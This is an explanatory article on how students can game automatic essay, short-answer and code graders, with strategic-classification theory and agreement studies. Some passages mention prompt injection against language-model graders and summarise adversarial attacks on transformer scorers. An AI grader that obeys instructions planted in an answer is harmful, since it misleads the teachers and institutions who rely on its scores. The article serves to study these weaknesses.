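# The fragility of automatic graders when students have reason to deceive them

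## Automatic graders and what makes one fragile

An automatic grader is a program that scores a student's answer without a person reading it first. Automatic graders mark essays, short written answers and computer code, both in homework and in examinations on which a university place or a residence permit depends. In 1966, the researcher Ellis Page reported that a computer's essay scores were indistinguishable from those of human raters. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL examinations, has used a grader called e-rater since 1999. Companies now sell "AI essay graders" to instructors, as *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes.

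Developers usually test a grader on answers from people who are trying to do the task. But the students it later scores benefit from a higher score however they get it, and some will game the grader by changing an answer in ways that raise the score without improving the quality. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) attributes this incentive to the combination of high stakes and automation. *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) calls essay graders "potentially fragile" wherever users have reason to deceive them, and gives the classroom as an example. How much a student can gain by gaming depends first on which features of the answer the grader uses.

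### What each kind of grader reads

The oldest kind computes some numbers from the text and adds them up with weights. The second version of e-rater, which Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe in detail, uses ten. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two concern structure: "organization" compares the essay with a minimal five-paragraph plan, and "development" is the average length of the parts of that plan. Another two record how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays which human raters had already placed at each score level. The program then computes

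score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the essay lies above or below the average on a feature, w is the weight of that feature, and a and b put the result on the test's scale. Organization and development generally carried the largest weights. The two vocabulary comparisons, the only features tied to the topic, averaged 15% between them. No term in the sum stands for whether a claim is true or an argument follows.

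A fine-tuned neural scorer takes the text itself as input, rather than a list of features, and learns in training which properties of the text matter. Developers start with a network that has already learned the statistics of a language, feed it essays with their human scores, and adjust it until its output comes close to those scores. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) dates this approach from BERT, which Google released in 2018. On Brazilian entrance-exam essays, Silveira and colleagues compared neural graders with a plain linear regression on 72 text features, and the regression came last on only two of the five marking criteria. They read this as a hint that the neural graders exploit simple features too.

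Both kinds are trained scorers, meaning that developers fit them to human-scored answers. The usual grader for short factual answers is also a trained scorer, but it works by lookup. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example, ACTA, a system from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States. ACTA turns a new answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar answer that people have already marked. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, ACTA copies that answer's mark (right or wrong).

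A language-model grader is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, that receives a rubric and an answer and returns a score. It may need no human-scored examples. How closely it follows the rubric is hard to establish. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave models either the names of the traits to score or their full descriptions. For their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, the full descriptions improved agreement with human readers when the model gave one overall score, but mostly worsened it when the model scored several traits.

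In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small open models. For each trait, they found the direction that separates good essays from copies damaged in that trait, then pushed the activity along it during scoring. When an essay had damaged grammar, pushing along the grammar direction worked barely better than pushing along the vocabulary direction, with an advantage of about 2% of the effect. These were base models of roughly 10 billion parameters at most, without the later training that commercial models receive, so the result may not carry over, but it still gives reason to doubt that a separate mark for grammar reflects grammar alone. Language-model graders also receive the rubric and the answer as one stream of text, so an answer can contain words that the model treats as an instruction, which researchers call prompt injection.

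Test-based code graders run the student's program on a set of inputs, compare the outputs with the expected ones, and award marks for each test it passes. They can ignore the wording of the answer, so a program that merely stores the right output for each test passes, just as a correct program does.

### The construct and its stand-ins

That last case shows the general problem most simply. A test's construct is the skill or knowledge that its makers want to measure, here the ability to write a program that solves the problem for any input. The grader measures something else that usually accompanies the construct. Attali and Burstein use terms from Page and his colleague Petersen, who called an intrinsic quality, such as fluency, a "trin" and a measurable approximation to it a "prox". Gaming the grader raises the prox without improving the trin.

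The two can also diverge because a test's makers leave out what a machine cannot score. Cushing (2025) argues in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* that a commitment to automated question-writing and scoring limits how fully the Duolingo English Test can represent academic English. The report was published by ETS, whose TOEFL competes with Duolingo's test, so the argument deserves somewhat less weight.

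Essay length is the standard example of a prox. Attali and Burstein cite a common finding that a grader which considers only length agrees with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other, though they add that such a grader is clearly not valid. It does so well because people with more to say tend to write more. In ASAP 2.0, a benchmark of 24,728 American school essays, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between word count and the human score.

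Essay length is also hard to keep out of a score. The designers of e-rater tried to make their features independent of length by dividing error counts by the number of words. But many essays have no errors of a given type, and these zeros cause statistical problems, so the designers added one to every count before dividing. A faultless 200-word essay then has an error rate of 1/200 and a faultless 400-word essay has a rate of 1/400, so the longer essay appears to have fewer errors per word.

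A correlation between length and score does not by itself show that padding raises scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that six language-model graders gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet two families of writers had nearly equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote more than twice as much as the other. The longer answers to a given question scored higher because they covered more of the rubric, and a wordier style did not help. However, the answers came from language models doing the task, none of which was padding on purpose.

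It is just as risky to infer from a low correlation between scores and length that a grader ignores length. On ASAP 2.0, the scores from Llama 3.1 70B correlated with length at only 0.47, and Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model's scores follow the rubric's content more strictly than people's do. That may be so, but the model's scores agreed only moderately with the readers', and noisier scores correlate less with everything, including length. To find out whether a grader rewards length, someone has to lengthen an answer without improving it and submit both versions.

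### Measuring agreement

Validation studies seldom do that. They report agreement with human readers, most often as quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic compares two sets of scores for the same answers, corrects for agreement expected by chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose a human reader and two automatic graders, A and B, score the same 20 essays from 1 to 3. Each cell gives the number of essays.

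| Reader's score | A gives 1 | A gives 2 | A gives 3 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Both graders match the reader on 16 essays out of 20. A's four misses are of one point each, so its squared disagreements add up to 4. B's four misses are of two points each, which makes 16. For the chance correction, imagine a grader that hands out the same marks (five 1s, ten 2s, five 3s) at random. On average 10 essays would be one point off and 2.5 would be two points off, for a total of 10 × 1 + 2.5 × 4 = 20. Kappa is one minus the observed total divided by the chance total:

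A: 1 − 4/20 = 0.80

B: 1 − 16/20 = 0.20

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric reached 0.60 on ASAP 2.0.

Suppose we scale A's table up to 1,000 essays, and ten students whose essays deserve a 1 discover a trick that gets them a 3. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.76. A developer could easily overlook that drop, although the trick works every time and raises a score from the bottom of the scale to the top. If the validation sample contains no such essays, kappa does not change.

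The automatic grader ACTA had an F1 score of 0.98 on real examination answers (F1 is an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect). Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues then gave it simulated answers that mixed correct diagnoses with plausible wrong ones. The marking rules count such answers as incorrect, but ACTA marked 43.5% of them correct.

### Fragility as a quantity

Agreement is an average over the answers that people happened to write. Fragility concerns the most overrated answer that someone could write on purpose. Let G(a) be the grader's score for an answer a, H(a) the score that a competent reader would give it, and C(a) what the answer costs the student in time, effort or money. The fragility of the grader at cost c is then

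F(c) = the maximum of G(a) − H(a) over all answers a that the student can deliberately reach with C(a) ≤ c

F cannot fall as c grows, because a student who can put in more effort can still give any answer that takes less. The low end of the curve matters most, because few students will bother with even the easiest trick if it takes as long to master as honest writing. Formal models of gaming start from that comparison.

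The nearest precedent is a measure that ETS patented, described by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (2019). They alter a set of real answers, all in the same way and without adding content, for example by repeating the text or inserting words from the question, and record the average rise in the grader's score. They then search for the combination of alterations that produces the largest rise. For one of the three scoring engines in their example, certain combinations raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten questions.

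This measure compares the grader's scores before and after an alteration, so nobody has to reread the altered answers. However, it understates the excess when a reader would mark the alteration down. For example, if the grader and a reader both give an essay a 3, and after padding the grader gives it a 4 and the reader a 2, the patent's measure records a rise of 1, but the excess is 2. The measure also covers only the listed alterations, and a student may think of others.

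H(a) is also hard to determine. Some candidates in English tests memorise a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. According to Samant and colleagues, raters who meet a template for the first time often give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same language several times. When 4,000 responses were each read twice to check for a template, the two judgements matched for 77% of them. A study of fragility therefore has to specify how much its competent reader knows about the tricks candidates are using.

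F should leave out grading errors that students cannot exploit. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, found that model graders matched the human expert's final grade on at most 32.8% of 101 school-leaving examinations. That is poor accuracy, but a student cannot exploit an error that nobody can predict, except by making many tries. If each rewording draws a fresh, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the best of five tries will exceed the deserved score by about 1.2σ on average, even without deception.

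It also makes sense to correct any constant offset in the grader's marks before computing F, because the offset can hide the effect of a trick. On one set of essays by English learners, Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about one point too harshly on a five-point scale. A trick that added one point would only raise a student's mark to the human mark, so F would be zero even though the student had gained a one-point advantage over honest classmates.

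Students deceive a grader to raise their scores, whereas bias against groups usually lowers scores and affects people who did nothing to cause it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two model graders gave lower essay scores for informal language and non-native phrasing. A grader can be both biased and fragile. The two problems may share a cause, since in both the grader responds to surface features, but they have different remedies.

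A student who hands in a good AI-written essay as their own work deceives the teacher about who wrote it. The grader's score may still be right for the text, matching the score a human reader would give. In that case, G(a) − H(a) is zero, and repairing the grader would not prevent the deception.

### What a deceiver knows, can do and wants

F depends on which answers a student can reach, so a value of F means little without a threat model, which states the assumptions about the deceiver. A threat model for graders has five parts, and the table lists them for two settings.

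| Part | Classroom, after Silveira and colleagues | English test, after Samant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the grader | None of the model, only hunches that students share | Templates and tips from forums, influencers and preparation companies |
| Number of tries | Repeated use over a term | Retakes of the test |
| Feedback | The final score | Test results and other candidates' accounts |
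| Effort available | As little as possible | Enough to memorise a template |
| Goal | The best grade without writing properly | A score that helps with a job, a course or residence |

What students know about a grader limits how well they can deceive it. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which word to change, but Silveira and colleagues exclude such methods as unrealistic for a class. Their simulated students are still rather well informed, because their hunches come from the weights of a regression on human-scored essays, which real students do not have. The experiment tests what happens once a class has hit on the right ideas, not whether it would hit on them.

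Repeated tries help a student most when each one returns a score, because the student can keep the changes that raised it and discard the rest without understanding how the grader works. In an exam with one sitting and results days later, only a trick prepared in advance helps. The best such trick is a universal one, which works on many questions and can be used without knowing the question or the rubric. Candidates can also pool what they learn from separate sittings, so a limit of one try per person protects the grader less than it seems to. Developers face no such limit. Higgins and colleagues discuss searches over more than 200 combinations of alterations, which no single candidate could try on a live test.

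How many undeserved points a student needs depends on the student's goal. Silveira and colleagues counted a grader as fooled when it gave a worthless essay 600 points out of 1,000, because Brazilian schools usually require 6 or 7 out of 10 to pass. A grader that never gives such an essay more than 500 is safe by that standard, but it may not be safe against a student whose honest essay is worth 550 and who needs only 50 more points.

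## What theory predicts when students respond to the grading rule

A student's decision to game a grader depends on how much effort the trick takes, how much it raises the grade, and how much honest work would raise it for the same effort. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this choice, usually for loan applicants or spammers and sometimes for students. The models cannot predict what share of a class will cheat, but they can help work out which grading rules make cheating worthwhile and what a teacher gives up by guarding against it.

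### A published rule and a student who responds

The standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features, by spending money or effort, before Jury applies it. In the paper's example of school admissions, the number of books in a home looks like a useful predictor because it correlates with a child's success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy books that nobody reads. The correlation then breaks down. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

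Write f for the rule, x for the features a person starts with, and c(x, y) for the cost of changing them to y. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

He therefore changes something only if the rule would otherwise reject him and he can reach acceptance for less than 2, the difference between the two outcomes. Write Δ(x) for the features he ends up with and h(x) for the correct decision about him. Jury's accuracy is the probability that

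f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Jury applies its rule f to a person's features after he has changed them, but the correct decision, h(x), depends on his original features x. Jury's accuracy is how often the rule's decision on the changed features matches h(x). An agreement study on good-faith answers measures how often f(x) = h(x), which is the same as Jury's accuracy only if nobody responds to the rule.

Suppose that honest marks run evenly from 0 to 100 and that the students who deserve to pass are those above 60. Padding an essay takes 0.2 units of effort for each mark it adds, and passing is worth 2 units of effort to a student, so a student will pad for up to 10 marks. If the pass mark is 60, every student above 50 passes. If the teacher raises it to 70, every decision is correct. A student with an honest mark of 61 pads up to 70 and passes, while a student with 59 would need 11 more marks, which would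 take more effort than passing is worth.

Hardt and colleagues prove that this kind of fix works whenever the cost is "separable", which roughly means that every state has a value and the cost of a move is the difference between two values. The best rule is then a cut-off on that value, and Jury can find it from a modest number of labelled examples. For costs in general, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

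Raising the pass mark does not get rid of the padding, though. Every student with an honest mark between 60 and 70 now has to pad to get the pass they already deserve. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving people must pay to be accepted. In the pass-mark example it works out like this:

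| Pass mark | Undeserved passes, as a share of all students | Average cost to a deserving student |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 70 | 0% | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds for a broad class of cost functions. Once people respond, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one also puts a higher burden on deserving people. Earlier work aimed for the most accurate rule, but that rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering, so a teacher could reasonably accept less accuracy and stop at 65.

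The burden is also uneven. A student who does not know the easy ways to pad, and so spends 0.4 units of effort per mark instead of 0.2, will pad for at most 5 extra marks. That student fails and a better-informed classmate passes if both have an honest mark of 63 and the pass mark is 70. Milli and colleagues found that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution makes its rule more accurate.

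### When studying beats cheating

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the correct decision about a person stays the same whatever that person changes, so no change counts as an improvement. This fits families who buy books they never read to influence a decision, but students can also raise their marks by learning. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) allow for this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* and ask when a grading rule will lead students to learn.

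Their student has a budget of effort B to divide among m activities, with xⱼ going to activity j. The teacher sees only marks, never the effort behind them. Mark i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

where αⱼᵢ is the yield of activity j on mark i, and is zero if the activity does nothing for that mark. The function fᵢ turns the total into a mark. It always rises but may flatten out, so that the tenth hour adds less than the first. The teacher publishes a rule that combines the marks into a grade, and the student divides the budget to get the highest grade.

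The classroom example has two marks, Fₜ for a test and Fₕ for homework, and three activities. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and looking up homework answers online raises only the homework mark. An hour of studying yields sₜ on the test and sₕ on the homework, while an hour of cheating yields kₜ on the test or kₕ on the homework. The grade is βₜFₜ + βₕFₕ, and the teacher chooses the weights βₜ and βₕ.

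Consider a student who studies for an hour. Cheating on the test for sₜ/kₜ hours would have done as much for the test mark, and copying for sₕ/kₕ hours would have done as much for the homework mark. If

sₜ/kₜ + sₕ/kₕ < 1

then the two together take less than an hour, and the student can use the time left over to push the marks higher still. Studying is then a waste of time, however the teacher weights the marks. If the sum is at least 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighting makes studying the best use of the whole budget.

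With linear returns, where a mark is simply the total, the proof takes a few lines. An hour of studying adds βₜsₜ + βₕsₕ to the grade, an hour of cheating on the test adds βₜkₜ, and an hour of copying adds βₕkₕ. Studying is at least as good as both when

βₕ/βₜ ≥ (kₜ − sₜ)/sₕ and βₜ/βₕ ≥ (kₕ − sₕ)/sₜ

The first condition limits how much the test can count, and the second limits how much the homework can count. The two left-hand sides multiply to 1. So if cheating yields more than studying on each piece of work, both conditions can hold only when the right-hand sides multiply to 1 or less. That requirement simplifies to sₜ/kₜ + sₕ/kₕ ≥ 1.

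Suppose the student has 10 hours, and each hour of studying adds 1 point to both the test and the homework, while each hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to only one of them. The ratios of studying's yield to cheating's sum to 1.33, and any test-to-homework weighting between 1:2 and 2:1 makes studying the best choice. At 50:50, ten hours of studying gives 10 on both pieces and a grade of 10, while ten hours of cheating on the test gives 15 on the test, 0 on the homework and a grade of 7.5. At 80:20, studying still gives a grade of 10, but cheating on the test gives 12. Cheating raises either mark faster, and studying wins in the middle range only because each hour of it raises both marks. Goodhart's law is therefore not inevitable, because under the right weights the marks can still reflect learning even when students aim at them.

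If cheating yields 3, the ratios sum to only 0.67. A student who spends five hours on each kind of cheating gets 15 on both pieces, against 10 for studying, so no weighting can make studying the better choice. A more complex formula, such as one with a bonus for doing well on both pieces, would not help either, because the student who cheats would get the bonus too. Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem extends this to all monotone rules, meaning those where higher marks never lower the grade and there is always some mark a student can raise to improve it. If any monotone rule leads students to a given division of effort, a weighted sum can do so as well.

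Changing the yields can help. Suppose supervising the test cuts the yield of cheating on it from 3 to 1.2, while copying homework still yields 3. The ratios now sum to 1.17, and studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between two and five times as much as the homework. Homework with an easily gamed grader can therefore count for up to a third of the grade if the test is supervised.

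In this example each way of cheating works on only one piece of work, which may not be true of automatic grading. With the yield for cheating back at 1.5, students might also have a trick that yields 1.5 on both marks at once, perhaps because the same program grades both and rewards the same padding. Forty minutes of that trick would raise both marks as much as an hour of studying, so no weighting of the marks would deter it. A second mark protects the first only if no trick raises both for less effort than studying. Similarly, changing the weights on the features inside a trained scorer will not deter padding if padding raises all the features together.

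Diminishing returns and the size of the budget affect which weighting works, but not whether one exists, because swapping studying for cheating leaves the totals inside fₜ and fₕ unchanged. Suppose that after a term of studying, a little more effort adds half as much to the test mark as it used to, while its effect on the homework mark stays the same. The workable range in the first example then shifts from between 1:2 and 2:1 to between 1:1 and 4:1. A teacher who misjudges how quickly returns fall could easily choose a weighting outside the new range.

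When the teacher wants students to do a mixture of activities, the average of two workable weightings may not be workable, and Kleinberg and Raghavan construct a case where it isn't. The average is always workable if the teacher wants only a single activity.

### Telling improvement from gaming

The teacher in that model knows in advance which activities are worth encouraging, but in practice this is not always clear. Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder), and nobody wants the last, cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between.

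*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. A response to the rule is improvement if it raises the true quality along with the score, and gaming if it raises only the score. In the paper's example, an employer counts a programmer's contributions to open-source projects. This encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if better programmers merely tend to contribute more. The same distinction applies to rare words in essays. They could correlate with human scores because a wider vocabulary makes essays better or because good writers just happen to have one, and the correlation would look the same in either case.

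Miller and colleagues prove that a method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, where one exists, could also be used to determine which variables cause which. Observational data cannot always settle that. So even a large agreement study on good-faith answers cannot by itself show that rewarding a feature will make students write better. Showing that requires an experiment or causal knowledge from elsewhere.

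However, a feature that does not itself cause quality can still be worth grading on. In an example from the same paper, the score depends only on an effect of quality, but changing that effect together with its cause takes less effort than changing it alone, so people change both and improve. Essay length may sometimes work this way. The easiest way for a student with plenty to say to write more is to add content, but a student who has memorised a paragraph can more easily paste it in, so the same grading rule can encourage improvement in one class and gaming in another.

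Students' responses can even help show which features matter. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university that predicts applicants' success from their school grades and the make of car their parents drive to a visit day. Both correlate with success in the old data. If the university puts weight on cars, families rent better ones but the students do no better at university. The correlation weakens, and the university gives cars less weight when it refits its formula. Grades keep their weight because applicants respond by working harder at school, which helps them do better at university. In a simple linear model, with a suitable rule for choosing between formulas that fit equally well, the university eventually recovers the true weight of every feature.

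An automatic grader would benefit from this only if people continued to score some of the answers. The university later sees how its students do, which gives it a check independent of the formula, but a developer who refits a grader to the grader's own scores learns nothing. The benefit also depends on the kind of gaming. Padding really does make an essay longer, so padded essays with low human scores would weaken the link between length and quality, just as rented cars do. But Bechavod and colleagues exclude deceit such as cheating in an exam, because it never changes what the student knows, whichever feature it targets, and so can't show which features matter.

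### Secrecy against disclosure

Keeping the grading rule secret can make gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results. They accept that it may sometimes be necessary. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that crowdsourced data to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit-scoring formula.

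Ghalme and colleagues also measure what secrecy costs the institution. Students who cannot see the rule f will respond to their best guess at it, f̂. The price of opacity is

(error rate when students respond to f̂) − (error rate when students respond to f)

If it is positive, the institution makes fewer mistakes by publishing.

The pass mark of 70 made every decision correct when students knew it. If the teacher keeps it secret and students believe it is 68, everyone with an honest mark between 58 and 68 pads up to 68 and fails. Those between 68 and 70 see no need to pad and fail too. The failing students with honest marks above 60 deserved to pass. They make up 10% of the class, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points, even though only 2% of students have honest marks between 68 and 70. The effect is this large because students who pad stop exactly at the pass mark they believe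 in. If they had guessed 72, only those between 60 and 62 would have wrongly given up, and the price of opacity would have been 2 points.

A published rule shows every student the easiest way to pass, so keeping it secret can only turn passes into fails. Whether this makes grading more accurate depends on whether the students who now fail deserved to pass. With the unadjusted pass mark of 60, publishing the rule lets undeserving students between 50 and 60 pass. If the mark is secret and students believe it is 58, those students stop short of 60 and fail. Every decision is then correct, and the price of opacity is −10 points. Ghalme and colleagues also report cases where the price of opacity is negative, and note that a secret rule with no allowance for gaming can even outperform the best public one.

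Most automatic graders resemble the unadjusted pass mark, because developers fit them to good-faith answers. Keeping the grading rule secret may well help such a grader, but probably not for long if students can submit repeatedly and see a score each time. The theoretical case for disclosing the rule is strongest when the grader is already robust.

Keeping the grading rule secret also affects students unequally. In experiments on loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy did more harm to people with few social connections, who can learn from fewer acquaintances' results.

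Secrecy can also change what students work on. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025), a person who knows the rule, and for whom each unit of effort is equally hard, can do no better than put all their effort into the one feature with the best return. People who are uncertain about the rule favour features that they expect to matter more and are surer about, which may not be the ones the evaluator wants. If students are certain that a grader rewards length but doubt that it rewards a good argument, secrecy pushes them towards length. Similarly, the 50:50 weighting of test and homework cannot steer students who do not know about it. These arguments favour publishing the criteria and the weights of the marks, but they do not rule out withholding how a grader with known faults works.

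### Detection, penalty and effort

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's (2025) model, from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, each person can manipulate, improve or do nothing. The payoff of each action is how much it raises the chance of acceptance, minus the effort it takes. Manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score more. They find that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold, which moves unqualified people from manipulation to improvement.

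A simplified version shows why. Suppose that passing is worth 1 and that effort is measured on the same scale. A trick adds up to 10 marks and takes 0.1 of effort, while studying adds up to 20 marks and takes 0.4. With a pass mark of 60, students between 50 and 60 use the trick, those between 40 and 50 study, and those below 40 do nothing. If the pass mark rises to 70, students between 50 and 60 have to study because the trick no longer gets them far enough, but those between 40 and 50, who used to study, now do nothing.

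That payoff leaves out the risk of getting caught, which many teachers rely on. The following extension is an illustration and not a published result. Measure everything in marks. A trick adds g marks if nobody notices, and takes effort worth e. With probability p somebody does notice, and the student then loses the gain and a further L marks. Honest work adds s marks for effort worth d. Gaming beats honest work when

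(1 − p)g − pL − e > s − d

or, solving for p, when

p < (g − e − s + d)/(g + L)

Suppose the trick adds 10 marks for effort worth 1, honest work adds 12 for effort worth 6, and the penalty is 20. Gaming is then the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 3/30, or 10%. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values at a time.

| Case | Gaming beats honest work if detection is below |
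|---|---|
| As above | 10% |
| No penalty beyond losing the gain | 30% |
| Honest work adds 8 marks, not 12 | 23% |
| Honest work takes effort worth 4, not 6 | 3% |
| The teacher wrongly penalises 5% of honest students | 15% |

Making honest work a third easier lowers the necessary detection rate from 10% to about 3%. To get the same effect from punishment alone, the teacher would have to raise the penalty from 20 marks to 80. Harsher penalties also do more harm to students who are falsely accused, and false accusations weaken the deterrent because they reduce what a student can expect to gain from honest work. A teacher can raise the detection rate by having a person reread some of the answers, but the deterrent depends on how likely students think they are to be caught, which may differ from the actual rate.

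### Rationality and knowledge

All these calculations assume that students work out their best response and carry it out. Milli and colleagues say that real people are unlikely to do so exactly. Some results hold anyway. For example, the proof by Miller and colleagues requires only that students get within a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. But the pass mark of 70 gives correct results only if all deserving students with honest marks between 60 and 70 pad their essays. If a fifth of them refuse on principle, or don't realise that they need to, then 2% of the class will fail even though they deserve to pass.

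Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in the model matter. They used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong cost function. It still classified more accurately than a standard method once there was even a little gaming. But they calculated the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function rather than observing how real spammers reacted to the new rule.

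Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher knows what every activity yields and that the yields are the same for all students, but students in real classes differ. If an hour of studying yields 1 and an hour of cheating yields 1.5, a 50:50 weighting makes studying the best choice. For a classmate who gets only 0.7 from an hour of studying, the ratios sum to 0.93, which is below 1, so no weighting will make studying the best choice. The teacher would have to make studying more productive for that student, perhaps through extra help, or make cheating less productive.

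## Agreement studies on benchmark answers, and how a classroom differs

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of automatic graders comes from agreement studies, in which nobody responds to the grader. Researchers start with a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. They use part of the set to train the grader, or to choose the wording of its instructions, and then have it score a held-out part. They report how well its scores agree with the human marks, usually as quadratic weighted kappa.

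Testing a grader on held-out answers helps detect whether it has memorised its training essays. It does little to show whether students could game the grader, because the same people wrote the held-out answers and the training essays, for the same reasons.

### The essay prize of 2012

The best-known set of answers comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored in 2012. The organisers gathered 22,029 essays from school tests in six American states, divided into eight sets, one per question. They published 60% of the essays with their scores and kept the rest for testing. Nine companies entered their graders in one round, and an open contest offered $100,000 in prizes. The winners' backgrounds included particle physics and data analysis, according to Quillen (2012), in *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners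 Announced*.

*How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) calls the essays the standard benchmark and counts 12,976 in the public release. The test essays' scores are not public, as *S-GRADES* (2026) notes, so later studies usually split the published essays into parts and test on each in turn after training on the others.

In April 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that the companies' graders scored these essays about as accurately as human readers, and the press repeated the claim. *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) argues that the data do not support the claim. Four of the eight sets tested reading, and their rubrics gave no credit for writing ability. The average answer in five sets was under 175 words. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and Perelman thinks a program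 could score the answers very well by counting key words and phrases. If he is right, a grader could agree closely with human readers on that set and still give full marks to a bare list of phrases.

Perelman also objects that the study held humans and machines to different standards. It compared the two human readers with each other, but compared each machine with a "resolved" score, which in four sets was the higher of the two readers' scores. If each reader is equally likely to give a borderline essay a 3 or a 4, the two readers will agree half the time. A machine that always gives such essays a 4 will match the higher score three times out of four, so it looks more reliable than the readers without judging any better.

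This cannot explain all the results, because on quadratic weighted kappa the machines also beat the readers on three sets that combined the two readers' scores. Classical test theory offers another reason why a machine can agree with people more than they agree with each other. It treats a reader's score as a true score plus random error. If two readers' scores correlate at r, a grader that always gave the true score would correlate with either reader at √r, and more strongly with their combined score. For r = 0.72, √r is 0.85. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) reports that on the first ASAP set, the two readers had a kappa of 0.721, while two trained scorers reached 0.803 and 0.856. A grader can therefore exceed human agreement just by being less noisy than a single reader, and it may still fail badly on kinds of essay that the set does not contain.

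Short answers were harder to score automatically. ASAP's second phase used over 27,000 answers averaging 50 words, and the organisers conceded that the software could not yet match human graders, according to EdSurge's *Hewlett Foundation announces winners of Short Answer Scoring Competition* (2012). Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined 890 later results on ten questions from this phase and found that language models still fell short of human agreement. Without further training on scored answers, even GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 did far worse than the 2012 baselines. The questions that people found easiest to score were sometimes the hardest for the models.

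### Agreement on recent coursework

The ASAP essays are old and many are short, so they are a poor guide to how current models would mark university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and measured agreement on the remaining 608. The highest kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

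All three models pulled marks towards the middle of the scale. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the machine marks differed by only about 3. Work that deserved less than 50 out of 100 received nearly 12 points too many on average, and first-class work received about 12 too few. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Asking a second model to check the first is therefore a weak safeguard, and averaging the three models' marks did not reliably improve on the best single model.

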